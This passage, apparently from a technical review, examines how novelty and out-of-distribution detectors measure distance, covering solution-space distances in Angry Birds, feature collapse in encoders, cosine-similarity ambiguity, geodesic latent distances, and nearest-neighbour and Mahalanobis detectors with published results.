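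According to the paper's abstract, the system "detects many nuisance novelties", meaning novelties that matter to the evaluator's standard but not to the agent's performance. It detected almost none in the two subtypes that the paper labels this way. The group concludes more cautiously that the method works if the designers anticipate the right variables. They deliberately chose variables this way, even including the walls' positions in case the walls moved. A function built this way is fully computable, but it covers only the novelties that someone anticipated.

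### Comparing solutions instead of states

Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, compare the ways of succeeding at a task before and after a change. This requires neither a list of variables nor an optimal agent, which they argue can be hard to obtain for the 2021 measure. They test their approach in Science Birds, a clone of the video game Angry Birds, in which the player launches birds at structures to destroy the pigs inside.

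A solution is a sequence of actions that wins a level, and the solution space is the set of all solutions. The distance between two solutions of the same length is the average distance between their corresponding actions, divided by the largest possible distance, so it lies between 0 and 1. The formula for whole solution spaces treats each length separately. On the most natural reading (the notation leaves it unclear what some of the divisors count), the distance for solutions of length n is

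D_n = [(number before − number after) + sum of nearest distances] / larger of the two numbers

where each nearest distance runs from an old solution to the closest new one. The result is the average of D_n over all lengths. The number of solutions comes in because a novelty that removes ways of winning should count as harder than one that merely shifts them.

Nobody can list every solution, so Nikonova and colleagues sampled them with 50 randomly initialised agents that played for 100 episodes. They did this on 100 levels for each of 12 novelties, with and without the novelty. They called a novelty easy if the distance was at most 0, medium if it was above 0 and up to 0.3, and hard if it was above 0.3, but gave no reason for these limits.

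The distance can be negative because a novelty may add solutions, and four of the 12 scores were below zero, so it is not a dissimilarity function in the framework's sense. It can also be zero for worlds that differ. For example, if a level has 10 solutions before the change and 12 after, and each old solution is 0.2 from its nearest new one, the sum is −2 + 10 × 0.2 = 0. With a novelty threshold on this score, a change that makes the game easier would never count as novel.

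Nikonova and colleagues proposed the distance to predict how much a novelty would hurt agents built to cope with change, not to test for novelty. They checked its predictions on more than 1,000 levels per novelty. The agents passed 39.5% of levels with easy novelties, 38.7% with medium ones and 22.1% with hard ones, so only the hard group stands out. The predictions are less accurate for single novelties. One "easy" novelty lowered the pass rate by 13 percentage points, as much as one of the three "hard" ones. Across all 12 novelties, the rank correlation between the distance and the change in pass rate is about −0.57, which has the expected sign but is moderate for so few cases. Nikonova and colleagues suspect that random agents and too few sampled levels caused the errors.

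The same research group has also tried to predict whether players will notice a change. In *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains*, Pinto, Xue and colleagues (2021) calculate how hard novelties in Angry Birds are to detect, using qualitative physics, which describes motion and contact without exact numbers. Their values were in line with how hard human players found the novelties to detect. The comparison with people is a useful check, but the method measures how easily a change can be noticed, and even a large change can be hard to notice.

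### Images without a simulator

The 2021 measure loses the most when the state is a photograph of a street, because T and M are both missing. No function T can run the street forward under an action that nobody took. M overwrites the observed quantities of a world state and keeps the hidden ones, but pixels are not quantities of the world, and editing them doesn't change where the cars are. A neural network trained to predict the next image could stand in for the simulator, but squaring the differences between the predicted and actual images brings back the weakness of raw pixel distances.

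The CartPole3D function uses positions and velocities from a simulator that reports each object separately. With a camera, another program would first have to find the objects, and a program trained to find balls may overlook the new kind of object that matters. The statistical method would still apply, because anyone can fit a distribution to the extreme values of any list of numbers, including a feature vector. But the designers chose the 64 variables for their meaning, and nobody can tell beforehand which of 512 learned features will respond to a bouncier wall. If one of those features raised an alarm, an engineer still wouldn't know what had changed.

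Solutions can be compared even when the world is observed through images, because the comparison uses only actions and whether they succeeded. However, the agents must be able to fail many times without lasting harm. Fifty agents with 100 episodes each make 5,000 random attempts, and the method needs another 5,000 in the unchanged world. This is possible in a game, which restores the level after every attempt. Nikonova and colleagues' motivating example is a self-driving car that encounters spilled motor oil. Such a car can't make thousands of random attempts on the oily road, or go back to the dry road to collect the other half of the data.

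## Does the answer depend on which representation is learned?

### Where the encoder belongs

In the framework of Boult and colleagues, an encoder can belong either to the perceptual operator, if engineers fix it in advance, or to the agent, if the agent trains it. Prijatelj and colleagues place it in both in their handwriting paper. Their formal definitions allow the perceptual operator to include feature extraction as well as the camera, so that the observation is a feature vector, but they describe the feature extractor in their system as a module of the agent. They also treat agent novelty and observation novelty as equivalent for this task.

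Evaluation depends on whether the encoder counts as part of the perceptual operator or part of the agent. Suppose a page by an unknown writer gets the same feature vector as an earlier page by a known one. If the encoder belongs to the perceptual operator, the two observations are identical, so the new writer is an imperceptible novelty that no agent could have detected. If the encoder belongs to the agent, the observations are the two images, which differ, so the new page may be an observation novelty that the agent ignored. An evaluator who counts only perceptible novelties would penalize the system for missing the new writer only in the second case.

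The agent can run the test for observation novelty itself if the encoder is part of the perceptual operator and the agent keeps the old feature vectors, because the feature distance can then serve as D_o. Otherwise the feature distance is only a substitute for D_o.

If an encoder is part of the perceptual operator, retraining it changes the operator. The test for observation novelty then compares new observations with ones that the old operator produced. The axes of the retrained feature space need not correspond to the old axes, so a page that the system processed yesterday could count as novel today. Engineers can avoid this by encoding the old images again, but only if they kept the images.

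When judging a trained system, it seems better to treat the encoder as part of the agent. Otherwise, if the encoder is bad, every novelty the system misses can count as imperceptible.

### One detector, four sets of features

Prijatelj and colleagues ran the same type of classifier on four sets of features. The classifier was the Extreme Value Machine, which calculates how likely an input is to belong to each known class and flags it as novel if the highest of these probabilities is below a threshold. It compared feature vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which depends on their directions but not on their lengths. The feature sets were:

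- Mean HOG, a hand-made description that records the directions in which brightness changes across a line of text and averages them (HOG stands for histogram of oriented gradients)
- 10-mean HOG, which is the same average followed by ten more, one for each successive stretch of the line
- ResNet50, the second-to-last layer of a network trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs
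- CRNN, the second-to-last layer of a network trained to transcribe handwriting, compressed to 1,000 numbers.

The pages came from an English collection and a French one. Prijatelj and colleagues split the data into five parts and tested on each in turn. Half of the English writers appeared in every part and each of the others in only one, so every test included unseen writers. The French collection has no writer labels, so all its pages counted as the work of one unknown writer.

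A separate task concerned the page's appearance. The system learned clean, noisy and antique-looking pages as familiar, and was given blurred and flipped pages as examples of novelty. The tests added pages flipped the other way and pages with inverted colours.

The table gives average results for deciding whether a page was novel. Normalised mutual information (NMI) is 0 when the decisions are unrelated to the correct labels and 1 when they determine them.

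| Features | Writers: accuracy | Writers: NMI | Appearance: accuracy | Appearance: NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean HOG | 0.875 | 0.665 | 0.639 | 0.326 |
| 10-mean HOG | 0.443 | 0.220 | 0.575 | 0.296 |
| ResNet50 | 0.423 | 0.213 | 0.063 | 0.009 |
| CRNN | 0.438 | 0.224 | 0.435 | 0.035 |

The accuracy columns probably measure something other than the share of correct verdicts. Prijatelj and colleagues also scored the combined task of either naming the writer or answering "novel", and the ResNet50 features reached an accuracy of 0.694 there. Every correct answer in the combined task is also a correct verdict on novelty, so the accuracy for novelty alone should be at least 0.694, but they report 0.423. The same mismatch occurs in six of the eight cases. The NMI scores are safer to rely on, and mean HOG also ranks first by NMI in both tasks.

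Prijatelj and colleagues were somewhat surprised that hand-made features performed best. They suggest that classifying ImageNet photographs has little in common with recognising handwriting styles. The transcription network must transcribe a word the same way whatever the handwriting, so style is mostly noise for it, and its last layers probably discard much of it. The compression that memory limits required may have lost more of it. They still expect features learned from handwriting to perform best eventually.

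But missing information can't be the whole explanation. The 10-mean HOG vector contains all of the mean HOG features, yet its NMI for writers is 0.220, compared with 0.665 for mean HOG alone. Prijatelj and colleagues attribute the drop to the number of input variables. Cosine similarity gives weight to every feature, so adding features changes the dissimilarity function. If the ten additional averages are about as large as the original one, they make up ten elevenths of the comparison. The experiment also used the same settings for all four feature sets, so another distance might have changed the ranking.

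HOG features performed best but still detected some kinds of novelty poorly. In a larger evaluation, the system using them detected 99% of lines with thickened letters but only 33% of lines whose letters had inverted pixel values. This is probably because the usual version of HOG treats a change from dark to light the same as a change from light to dark.

Prijatelj and colleagues also measured how far each unknown writer was from the nearest known one in slant, pen pressure, spacing and letter size. They expected the system to detect the more distant writers more easily, but the correlation between the summed distance and detection was only 0.12. They attribute this to a lack of variety among the unknown writers and an incomplete list of attributes. It may also be that writers who are similar in these attributes are not similar in the system's representation.

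### Feature collapse

An encoder can also map out-of-distribution inputs to the same features as familiar ones. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) call this feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*.

They give an example with two input variables, x₁ and x₂, which both normally stay within a few units of zero. Apart from occasional errors, the label depends only on the sign of x₁. The best classifier ignores x₂, so the encoder does not need to keep it. The input (1, 1000) is far from all the data, but it may get the same features as (1, 0). Whether this is a mistake depends on what x₂ is. An extreme value matters if x₂ is a medical measurement, but it can be ignored if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet.

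No choice of distance or threshold can repair a collapse, because every function of the feature vector gives the novel input the same score as the familiar one. The remedy has to act on the encoder, by making it preserve distances approximately. An encoder h is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that, for all inputs x and x′,

L₁·‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂·‖x − x′‖

The lower bound rules out collapse by requiring different inputs to have different features, and the upper bound stops a tiny change in the input from causing a huge change in the features.

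Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, describe three ways to impose the bounds:

- A two-sided gradient penalty makes training costlier when the output's sensitivity to the input departs from a fixed value in either direction.
- Spectral normalisation limits the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector. It needs residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.
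- Reversible networks have layers that can run backwards, so they lose nothing, but they need much more memory and can be hard to train.

The gradient penalty gives the weakest guarantee. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that it has no effect in directions perpendicular to the gradient, so a collapse is still mathematically possible, and they call their explanation of why it works speculative. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that van Amersfoort and colleagues' method did not train to reasonable quality on two larger image collections until spectral normalisation replaced the penalty.

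A residual layer turns x into x + g(x), and spectral normalisation limits how much g can stretch differences between inputs. If g stretches them by a factor of at most c, and c is below 1, the layer multiplies every distance by a number between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c = 0.5 and ten such layers, a distance can shrink about a thousandfold or grow about 58-fold. The encoder can't map two different inputs to the same point, but it can still change which inputs are close to which.

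Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested the constraint on two existing methods that put a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can become less certain the further an input is from the training data, on top of an encoder. The familiar inputs were small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the novel ones were photographs of house numbers. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random novel input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. Adding the constraint raised one method's AUROC from 0.498 to 0.959 and the other's from 0.876 to 0.958. Without the constraint, the first method still classified 93.6% of the familiar photographs correctly, so the problem could not be detected from its accuracy.

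However, the constrained and unconstrained encoders also differed in architecture, and only the constrained one had residual connections. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the protection against collapse to these connections. It also reports that adding input reconstruction to the training objective does not prevent collapse.

A more basic limitation is that the bounds refer to distances between inputs. For images, these are normally distances between pixel values, which the encoder was meant to replace. If L₁ and L₂ are close together, distances between features have the same faults as pixel distances. If they are far apart, the encoder can map two different inputs to almost the same features and still satisfy the bounds. Van Amersfoort and colleagues recognise a related problem, that enforcing sensitivity can reduce accuracy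 by making the network represent irrelevant changes. Their work leaves open which changes are irrelevant, as the example with the distant planet shows.

Researchers still use these remedies. *probly* (2026), a software library for estimating uncertainty, includes one method with a gradient penalty and one with spectral normalisation.

### Distances that training leaves open

Even when an encoder keeps all inputs apart, training may not determine the distances between them. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, prove this for a simple kind of recommender system. A table X records which users chose which items. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where A and B are matrices with k columns, and each row of B is the feature vector of one item. Training minimises

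‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

The first term is the prediction error, and the second, with strength λ, discourages large values. A and B occur only in the product ABᵀ. For any invertible diagonal matrix D, replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ gives the product ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ, so the predictions and the loss stay the same. But this replacement can rescale the coordinates of the item vectors by different amounts and so change the angles between them.

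For example, two items with vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Dividing the second coordinate by 10 gives (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a similarity of 0.98. Dividing the first coordinate instead gives −0.98. If the user vectors change to compensate, all three models make identical recommendations. When k equals the number of items, one choice of D makes the similarity between any two different items exactly 0. A novelty detector using these similarities would treat every item as novel unless it was an exact repeat.

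A different penalty, λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²), removes this freedom because it limits the user and item vectors separately. The solution is then unique except for rotations, which do not affect angles. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique similarities are good ones. In their simulation of 1,000 items in five known groups, the similarities looked very different depending on the rescaling, but the researchers give no numerical score for this.

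They expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, although they tested none. The argument partly carries over to an ordinary image classifier. Its last layer computes the class scores as W·h(x), where W is a matrix of weights, so multiplying the features by D and W by D⁻¹ changes no score. Two classifiers can therefore assign the same label to every image but disagree about which images are novel. Training often includes weight decay, which penalizes large weights in each layer and restricts the rescaling much as the separate penalty does. The scales of the features then depend on this penalty, which has nothing to do with similarity.

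*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from the training. If training requires every feature vector to have length 1, arbitrary rescaling is ruled out. For such vectors, 1 minus the cosine similarity is exactly half the squared Euclidean distance, so both measures rank neighbours identically. Dividing the vectors by their lengths after training does not help, because the rescaling has already changed their directions. The proof has a gap, since some rescalings preserve the length of every vector in special arrangements, such as when all coordinates have the same size, but the conclusion holds for many vectors in varied directions.

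The reply applies to many modern encoders, including CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions and normalises its vectors during training. It does not apply to the ResNet50 features in the handwriting experiment, which came from a standard classifier. The Extreme Value Machine applied cosine similarity to them afterwards, a practice that Steck and colleagues and Bouhsine warn against. Nobody has tested whether this contributed to the poor scores.

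Even a unique similarity may not be useful for detecting novelty. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that ordinary classifiers tend to give novel inputs shorter feature vectors than familiar inputs. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it misses this difference.

### Distances that survive retraining

Learned spaces can differ by more than rescaling. Retraining the same generative model from a different random start can bend and stretch the whole space. *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) investigates which distances remain the same. It studies models with a decoder, a function that turns a point in the learned space (a latent point) into data such as an image. A distance is identifiable if it is the same in all models that produce the same distribution of data.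 Identifiability alone does not make a distance useful, since a function that only checks whether two points match exactly is also identifiable.

They propose the geodesic distance instead. Decoding a path between two latent points gives a sequence of gradually changing images, and the path's length is the sum of the small differences between consecutive images. The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path. It is identifiable if the decoder is smooth, never gives two latent points the same output and does not flatten any direction, and if all the models can produce the same set of outputs. The latent space must also be bounded and closed, but this condition is purely technical. Euclidean distance between latent points is identifiable only if the decoded outputs form a surface without curvature, like a sheet of paper rolled up but not stretched.

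To test this, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different random starts and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. They did this for handwritten digits and for photographs of faces. Relative to their average, the geodesic distances varied less between models than the Euclidean ones, both for digits (t = −8.64) and for faces (t = −22.33). The face models were not guaranteed to give different outputs for different latent points, so the theorem does not cover the result for faces.

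This is the strongest evidence that learned distances can be more than accidents of training, but it applies to only some encoders. Classifiers and encoders such as CLIP have no decoder, so someone would have to train one first. Normalising flows, which are generative models with reversible layers, meet the conditions, but their latent space has as many dimensions as the image. If the decoder can produce every possible image, the shortest path between two images is a straight line, and the geodesic distance is just the pixel distance. The theorem is therefore most useful for models that compress the data, but common ones, such as the model for faces, may break its conditions.

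Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to choose how to measure the small differences between decoded images. Pixel distance is less misleading here than usual, because it is only used to compare nearly identical images. The calculation is also slow. Each distance requires its own search for the shortest path, so comparing a new state with a million recorded ones would take a million searches.

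The theorem also applies only to images that the decoder can produce, and these may not include a new kind of object. The encoder would still assign such an object a latent point, perhaps close to a familiar one, and the geodesic distance would not measure how much the decoded image differs from the input. The designer of a novelty detector would have to measure that difference separately and choose how much weight to give it.

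## How is distance computed in a learned feature space?

Most working detectors use the straight-line distance between feature vectors, which is simpler than the geodesic distance. The vectors come from a trained encoder, usually an image classifier without its last layer.

### Nearest neighbours

The simplest of these detectors is the framework's own test with the blanks filled in. The encoder h supplies the representation, Euclidean distance serves as the dissimilarity function, and the n training images x₁ to xₙ stand in for the experience. A new image x′ is novel if

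min over i from 1 to n of ‖h(xᵢ) − h(x′)‖ > δ

The record now holds encoded observations instead of world states, so the agent can run the test alone.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, generalised this test:

1. Run every training image through the encoder and take the output of the second-to-last layer.
2. Divide each feature vector by its length and store the result.
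3. Encode and divide the new image's vector in the same way.
4. Compute its Euclidean distance to every stored vector and sort the distances.
5. Take the k-th smallest as the novelty score.
6. Flag the image as novel if the score exceeds the threshold, which normally lets 95% of familiar images pass.

With k = 1 and without the division, this is exactly the formula above.

Researchers usually report the share of novel images classified as familiar at the 95% threshold. They call this the false positive rate because they treat "familiar" as the positive class. "Miss rate" is less confusing, since a false positive in novelty detection is normally a familiar image flagged as novel.

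Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k between 1 and 5,000. They chose 50 for CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training photographs in ten classes), 200 for CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and 1,000 for ImageNet. A larger k makes the score depend less on any single stored image, which is useful because large collections contain images that belong to none of their classes. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that 655 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are of this kind, such as a fish called a Denison barb labeled "electric ray". At the same rate, the 1.28 million training images would include about 17,000 of them. With k = 1, any one of these can make similar new images score as familiar.

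That result is correct under the framework's definition because the fish is in the record. With k = 50, the fish stays novel until the record holds 50 images close to it. Raising k therefore changes the test from whether anything similar has occurred to whether it has occurred often enough.

The choice of k matters little in some applications. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, applied the method to radar images with k at 1, 10 and 100 and considered the differences insignificant, although one network flagged 30.3% of a set of real images as novel at k = 1 and 18.2% at k = 100. The choice of network mattered more. They trained 50 copies of the network on noisy simulated images, each from a different random start, and examined four in detail. At k = 1, one of the four flagged 48.3% of the noise-free simulated images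 as novel and another 92.0%.

### Why the length of the vector gets in the way

Sun and colleagues found that dividing feature vectors by their length cut the average miss rate on ImageNet by 61 points, to 38.5%. Without this step, the detector must have missed nearly every novel image.

The distance between two feature vectors depends on their lengths as well as their directions, so two long vectors can be far apart even if they point the same way. In one network, familiar images have longer feature vectors than novel ones, which can make a novel image look more familiar than a familiar one. Suppose the record of familiar images contains (10, 0). A familiar image encoded as (22, 0) is at distance 12, while a novel image encoded as (0, 2) is at distance 10.2. If each vector is first divided by its length, the familiar image is at distance 0 and the novel one at 1.41.

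*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* suggests that the shorter vectors of novel inputs could in principle be a useful signal. But a nearest-neighbour distance makes shorter vectors look less novel, so it is better to discard their length.

The average distance to the k nearest neighbours worked about as well as the distance to the k-th neighbour. Features from the second-to-last layer worked better than those from a smaller output layer that the network uses only during training.

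### Distance from a class

Euclidean distance gives every feature equal weight, although some features vary widely among familiar images and others hardly at all. The Mahalanobis distance measures each difference against this ordinary variation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to the features of a trained classifier. From the N training images they calculate the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c, and one covariance matrix for all classes:

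Σ = (1/N) · sum over all training images of (h(xᵢ) − μ_c)(h(xᵢ) − μ_c)ᵀ

where μ_c is the mean of the image's own class. The diagonal of Σ contains the variance of each feature within the classes, and the other entries record how pairs of features vary together. The novelty score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

M(x′) = min over c of (h(x′) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x′) − μ_c)

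For example, suppose there are two features and two classes, with means (0, 0) and (10, 0). Within each class the first feature has a standard deviation of 3 and the second 0.5, and they vary independently. Σ then has 9 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the squared distance is the squared difference in the first feature divided by 9, plus the squared difference in the second divided by 0.25.

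An input at (3, 0) scores 9/9 = 1 against the first class and 49/9 ≈ 5.4 against the second, so its novelty score is 1. An input at (0, 2) scores 4/0.25 = 16 against the first class and about 27.1 against the second, so its novelty score is 16. Euclidean distance to the nearest mean would rank the first input as more novel, because its distance is 3 and the second input's is 2. The second input is more novel because familiar images almost never differ from their class mean by as much as 2 in the second feature.

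This also solves the problem with units. If the second feature's values halve, the input moves to (0, 1), the variance falls to 0.0625, and the score is still 1/0.0625 = 16. Any invertible linear change of the features cancels in the same way, so the rescaling that Steck and colleagues described does not affect the Mahalanobis score.

Lee and colleagues' score is a case of Liu and colleagues' class-based definition. As with the CartPole3D detector, an exact repeat of something unusual in the record can count as novel, here because the detector stores only the means and Σ. An input can also become novel because the system learned about something else, which can't happen under the minimum rule with a fixed function. When a new class arrives, Lee and colleagues average its covariance into Σ with the same weight as each old class's. If the new class in the example doesn't vary at all in the first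 feature, that feature's variance in Σ falls from 9 to 6, and the score of the input at (3, 0) rises from 1 to 1.5.

The method assumes that each class follows a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that such Gaussians lead to class probabilities of the form that a classifier's last layer computes. This is weak evidence for the assumption, because other feature distributions are compatible with the same last layer. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on the features of their own network and rejected the Gaussian assumption for every class.

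Lee and colleagues' best-known results also rely on more than the distance. With CIFAR-10 as familiar and photographs of house numbers as novel, the distance alone detected 54.5% of the house numbers at the 95% threshold. The full method detected 96.4%, but it also adjusted the pixels of each test image slightly and combined scores from all layers of the network, using weights fitted on validation samples.

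### Two repairs

The Mahalanobis score works less well when the novel images resemble the familiar ones. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort et al., 2021) attributes this to features that carry no information about novelty. The squared distance is a sum with one term for each independent direction in the feature space. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the novel one, the two differed clearly in the 120 directions with the most variance. They looked alike in the remaining directions, which still added terms to the sum.

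Uninformative directions can hide novelty. Suppose there are 500 of them and the features are Gaussian. Each adds about 1 to a familiar image's score, so the total is about 500, with a standard deviation of about 32 across images. If a novel image lies four standard deviations from the nearest class mean in one further direction, that direction adds only 16 to its score, which is too little to stand out from this variation.

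Ren and colleagues' remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all the training data without regard to class and subtracts the squared distance to it:

relative score = min over c of [M_c(x′) − M₀(x′)]

where M_c is the squared distance to class c and M₀ the squared distance to the overall Gaussian. In the uninformative directions the two Gaussians are nearly identical, so their terms cancel. AUROC on the CIFAR task rose from 75.0% to 81.1%, and on a task with DNA sequences from 53.1% to 69.0%. The score can be negative, which the framework doesn't allow for a dissimilarity, but adding a constant to all scores fixes that.

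The subtraction can remove useful information. If all familiar classes have the same mean in some direction, the terms for that direction cancel, including any that reveal a novelty. The relative score is therefore best at detecting novelties that differ from the familiar classes in the ways those classes differ from one another. The subtraction also helps less when training has already removed the useless features. After Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained network on CIFAR-100, the plain score reached 94.4% and the relative score 93.1%.

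The plain score can also get worse while the classifier improves. On the DNA task, its AUROC fell from 66.2% early in training to 53.1% at the end, while test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative score improved along with the accuracy.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, identified another fault, which is that feature vectors can vary in length far more than the Gaussian model predicts. If the features of a class were Gaussian, their lengths would hardly vary. With 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, for example, nearly all vectors would have a length between 30 and 34. When Müller and Hein drew samples from the Gaussians that the Mahalanobis score fits to one network's features, the lengths varied little, but the lengths of the real features varied far more, both between and within classes. In that network, short vectors got low novelty scores whether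 or not the image was familiar. This also explains why some detectors accept a plain black image as familiar, since it produces little activity in the network and so a short vector.

They fix this by dividing every feature vector by its length before calculating the means, the covariance and the score. They tested the fix on 44 ImageNet classifiers with five collections of novel images. The table shows average miss rates (%) for a few of the classifiers. "In21k" means the network was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet.

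| Encoder | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Relative | Mahalanobis++ | Relative++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 67.8 | 49.5 | 62.5 | 52.0 | 70.4 |
| ResNet50, contrastive training | 47.0 | 95.5 | 90.2 | 44.5 | 63.7 |
| SwinV2-B, In21k | 40.0 | 41.6 | 36.9 | 26.7 | 30.6 |
| ViT-B/16, In21k, augreg | 54.3 | 25.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 31.5 |
| EVA02-L, In21k | 25.8 | 19.7 | 21.1 | 17.7 | 20.4 |
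| Average of all 44 | 48.9 | 42.5 | 41.8 | 34.9 | 38.9 |

Mahalanobis++ beat the plain Mahalanobis score on all but three classifiers, and on 30 of them it beat every other method tested. Two of the three exceptions are networks trained with "augreg", a combination of data augmentation and regularisation, and their feature lengths already matched what a Gaussian predicts. But dividing features by their length loses the plain score's invariance to rescaling individual feature dimensions.

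The ranking in the table also depends heavily on the encoder. The two ResNet50 networks have the same architecture, but the plain Mahalanobis score beats nearest neighbours on one and misses nearly all the novel images on the other, which was trained contrastively (pulling the features of images from the same class together and pushing others apart). Sun and colleagues found that nearest neighbours did clearly better on an ordinary ResNet50, with a miss rate of 54.7% against 87.4% for the Mahalanobis score, but they used a partly different set of novel images. These results don't settle which distance is better in general.

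### What a query costs

A nearest-neighbour detector for ImageNet has to store 1.28 million vectors. With a ResNet50 encoder, each vector has 2,048 numbers, so the full set takes up 10.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Comparing one new image with all of them takes about 2.6 billion multiplications. The Mahalanobis score needs only 1,000 class means and one 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, which take up 25 megabytes. If the designer transforms the means in advance, scoring an image takes about 6 million multiplications, about 400 times fewer.

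A modern graphics processor can handle either method. Sun and colleagues measured 10.3 milliseconds per image for the full search and 7.0 for a detector that uses only the classifier's output, so the search added about 3 milliseconds. Their Mahalanobis detector took 35.8 milliseconds, longer than the arithmetic would suggest, probably because the implementation included extra steps.

The simplest way to reduce the time and storage needed is to store only a random sample of the training images. With 1% of the images and k reduced from 1,000 to 10, the time fell to 7.0 milliseconds and the storage to about 105 megabytes. The miss rate barely changed, from 38.5% to 39.2% on the contrastively trained network and from 54.7% to 54.3% on the ordinary one. This works because 10 out of 12,800 is the same fraction as 1,000 out of 1.28 million, so both scores measure the distance that contains the nearest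 0.08% of the stored images.

Subsampling does so little harm partly because a rule with k = 1,000 already fails to recognise rare objects. An object that appears in 50 training images can't have 1,000 close neighbours even in the full record. With k = 1, those 50 images would be enough to make the object familiar, but a 1% sample has a 60% chance of containing none of them. Sampling therefore approximates the framework's own rule much less accurately than it approximates the rule that Sun and colleagues tested.

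Approximate search stores all the vectors but compares a new vector with only some of them. A common method sorts the stored vectors into groups beforehand, compares the new vector with the centre of each group and searches only the closest groups. With 1,000 groups of about 1,280 vectors and a search of the ten closest, a query takes about 13,800 comparisons instead of 1.28 million. The search may miss the true nearest neighbour and return one farther away. If the distances it calculates are exact, this error can only make the novelty score too high, so at a fixed threshold it can add false alarms but not misses. Methods that also compress the vectors can make the score too high or too low. Sun and colleagues point out that such searches take milliseconds even with billions of images, but their experiments used exact search, so they don't show how much the approximation reduces accuracy.

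### Do distances lose their meaning in high dimensions?

An objection to all these methods comes from a theorem that Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved in 1999. The theorem concerns the distances from a query point to a set of data points, each divided by the average distance. If the variance of these relative distances goes to zero as the number of dimensions grows, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest approaches 1, so the nearest neighbour is hardly nearer than any other point.

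Independent features satisfy this condition. If a query and 1.28 million stored vectors each consisted of 2,048 independent numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution, the nearest stored vector would be only 6 or 7% closer to the query than the average one. A novelty detector in such a space would have to distinguish novel from familiar inputs within a very narrow range of distances.

Learned features may not meet the condition, for two reasons. Classifiers group images by class, so a fixed share of the stored vectors stays much closer to a familiar query than the rest, regardless of the number of dimensions. The features may also have a low intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways they vary. If each vector repeats its own ten numbers 200 times, it has 2,000 entries, but distances between such vectors behave exactly like distances in ten dimensions. Barkley, Culbertson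 and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, cite recent findings that intrinsic dimension strongly influences how well Mahalanobis detectors work.

Müller and Hein compared the lengths of a real network's feature vectors with those of vectors drawn from a high-dimensional Gaussian. The Gaussian lengths concentrate around one value, but the network's had heavy tails. So the network's features don't concentrate the way a Gaussian's do, at least when measured from the origin. This is only indirect evidence about distances between images, on which the theorem depends.

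Concentration is not always harmful. The feature vectors of a ViT-B/16 network with augreg training had the lengths that a Gaussian predicts, and the plain Mahalanobis score did very well on them because many small differences add up. Suppose a novel image is off by 0.3 standard deviations in each of 1,024 independent features, too little to detect in any one of them. This adds about 92 to the squared distance, which has a standard deviation of about 45. High dimensionality therefore helps when many features reveal the novelty and hurts when only a few do, as in Ren and colleagues' analysis.

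### Where distance methods stand

The first results for these detectors are now mainly of historical interest. Lee and colleagues tested whether they could tell house numbers from animals and vehicles, which is easy by current standards. A harder task is to detect CIFAR-10 images as novel when CIFAR-100 is familiar. Networks that Ren and colleagues trained from scratch reached an AUROC of 81% on this task in 2021. Barkley and colleagues reached 94.3% in 2026 with DINOv3-L, a large encoder trained on unlabelled images, without fine-tuning it or using labels.

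One study compared two detectors on 59 combinations of encoder and task, covering both images and text. The first measures Mahalanobis distance from the mean of all familiar features, ignoring classes. The second, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and uses it to estimate how typical a new vector is of its surroundings. With older or smaller encoders, which detector did better depended on the data. With the largest encoders, both did well and the difference between them was negligible. This suggests that choosing a better distance helps less as encoders improve.

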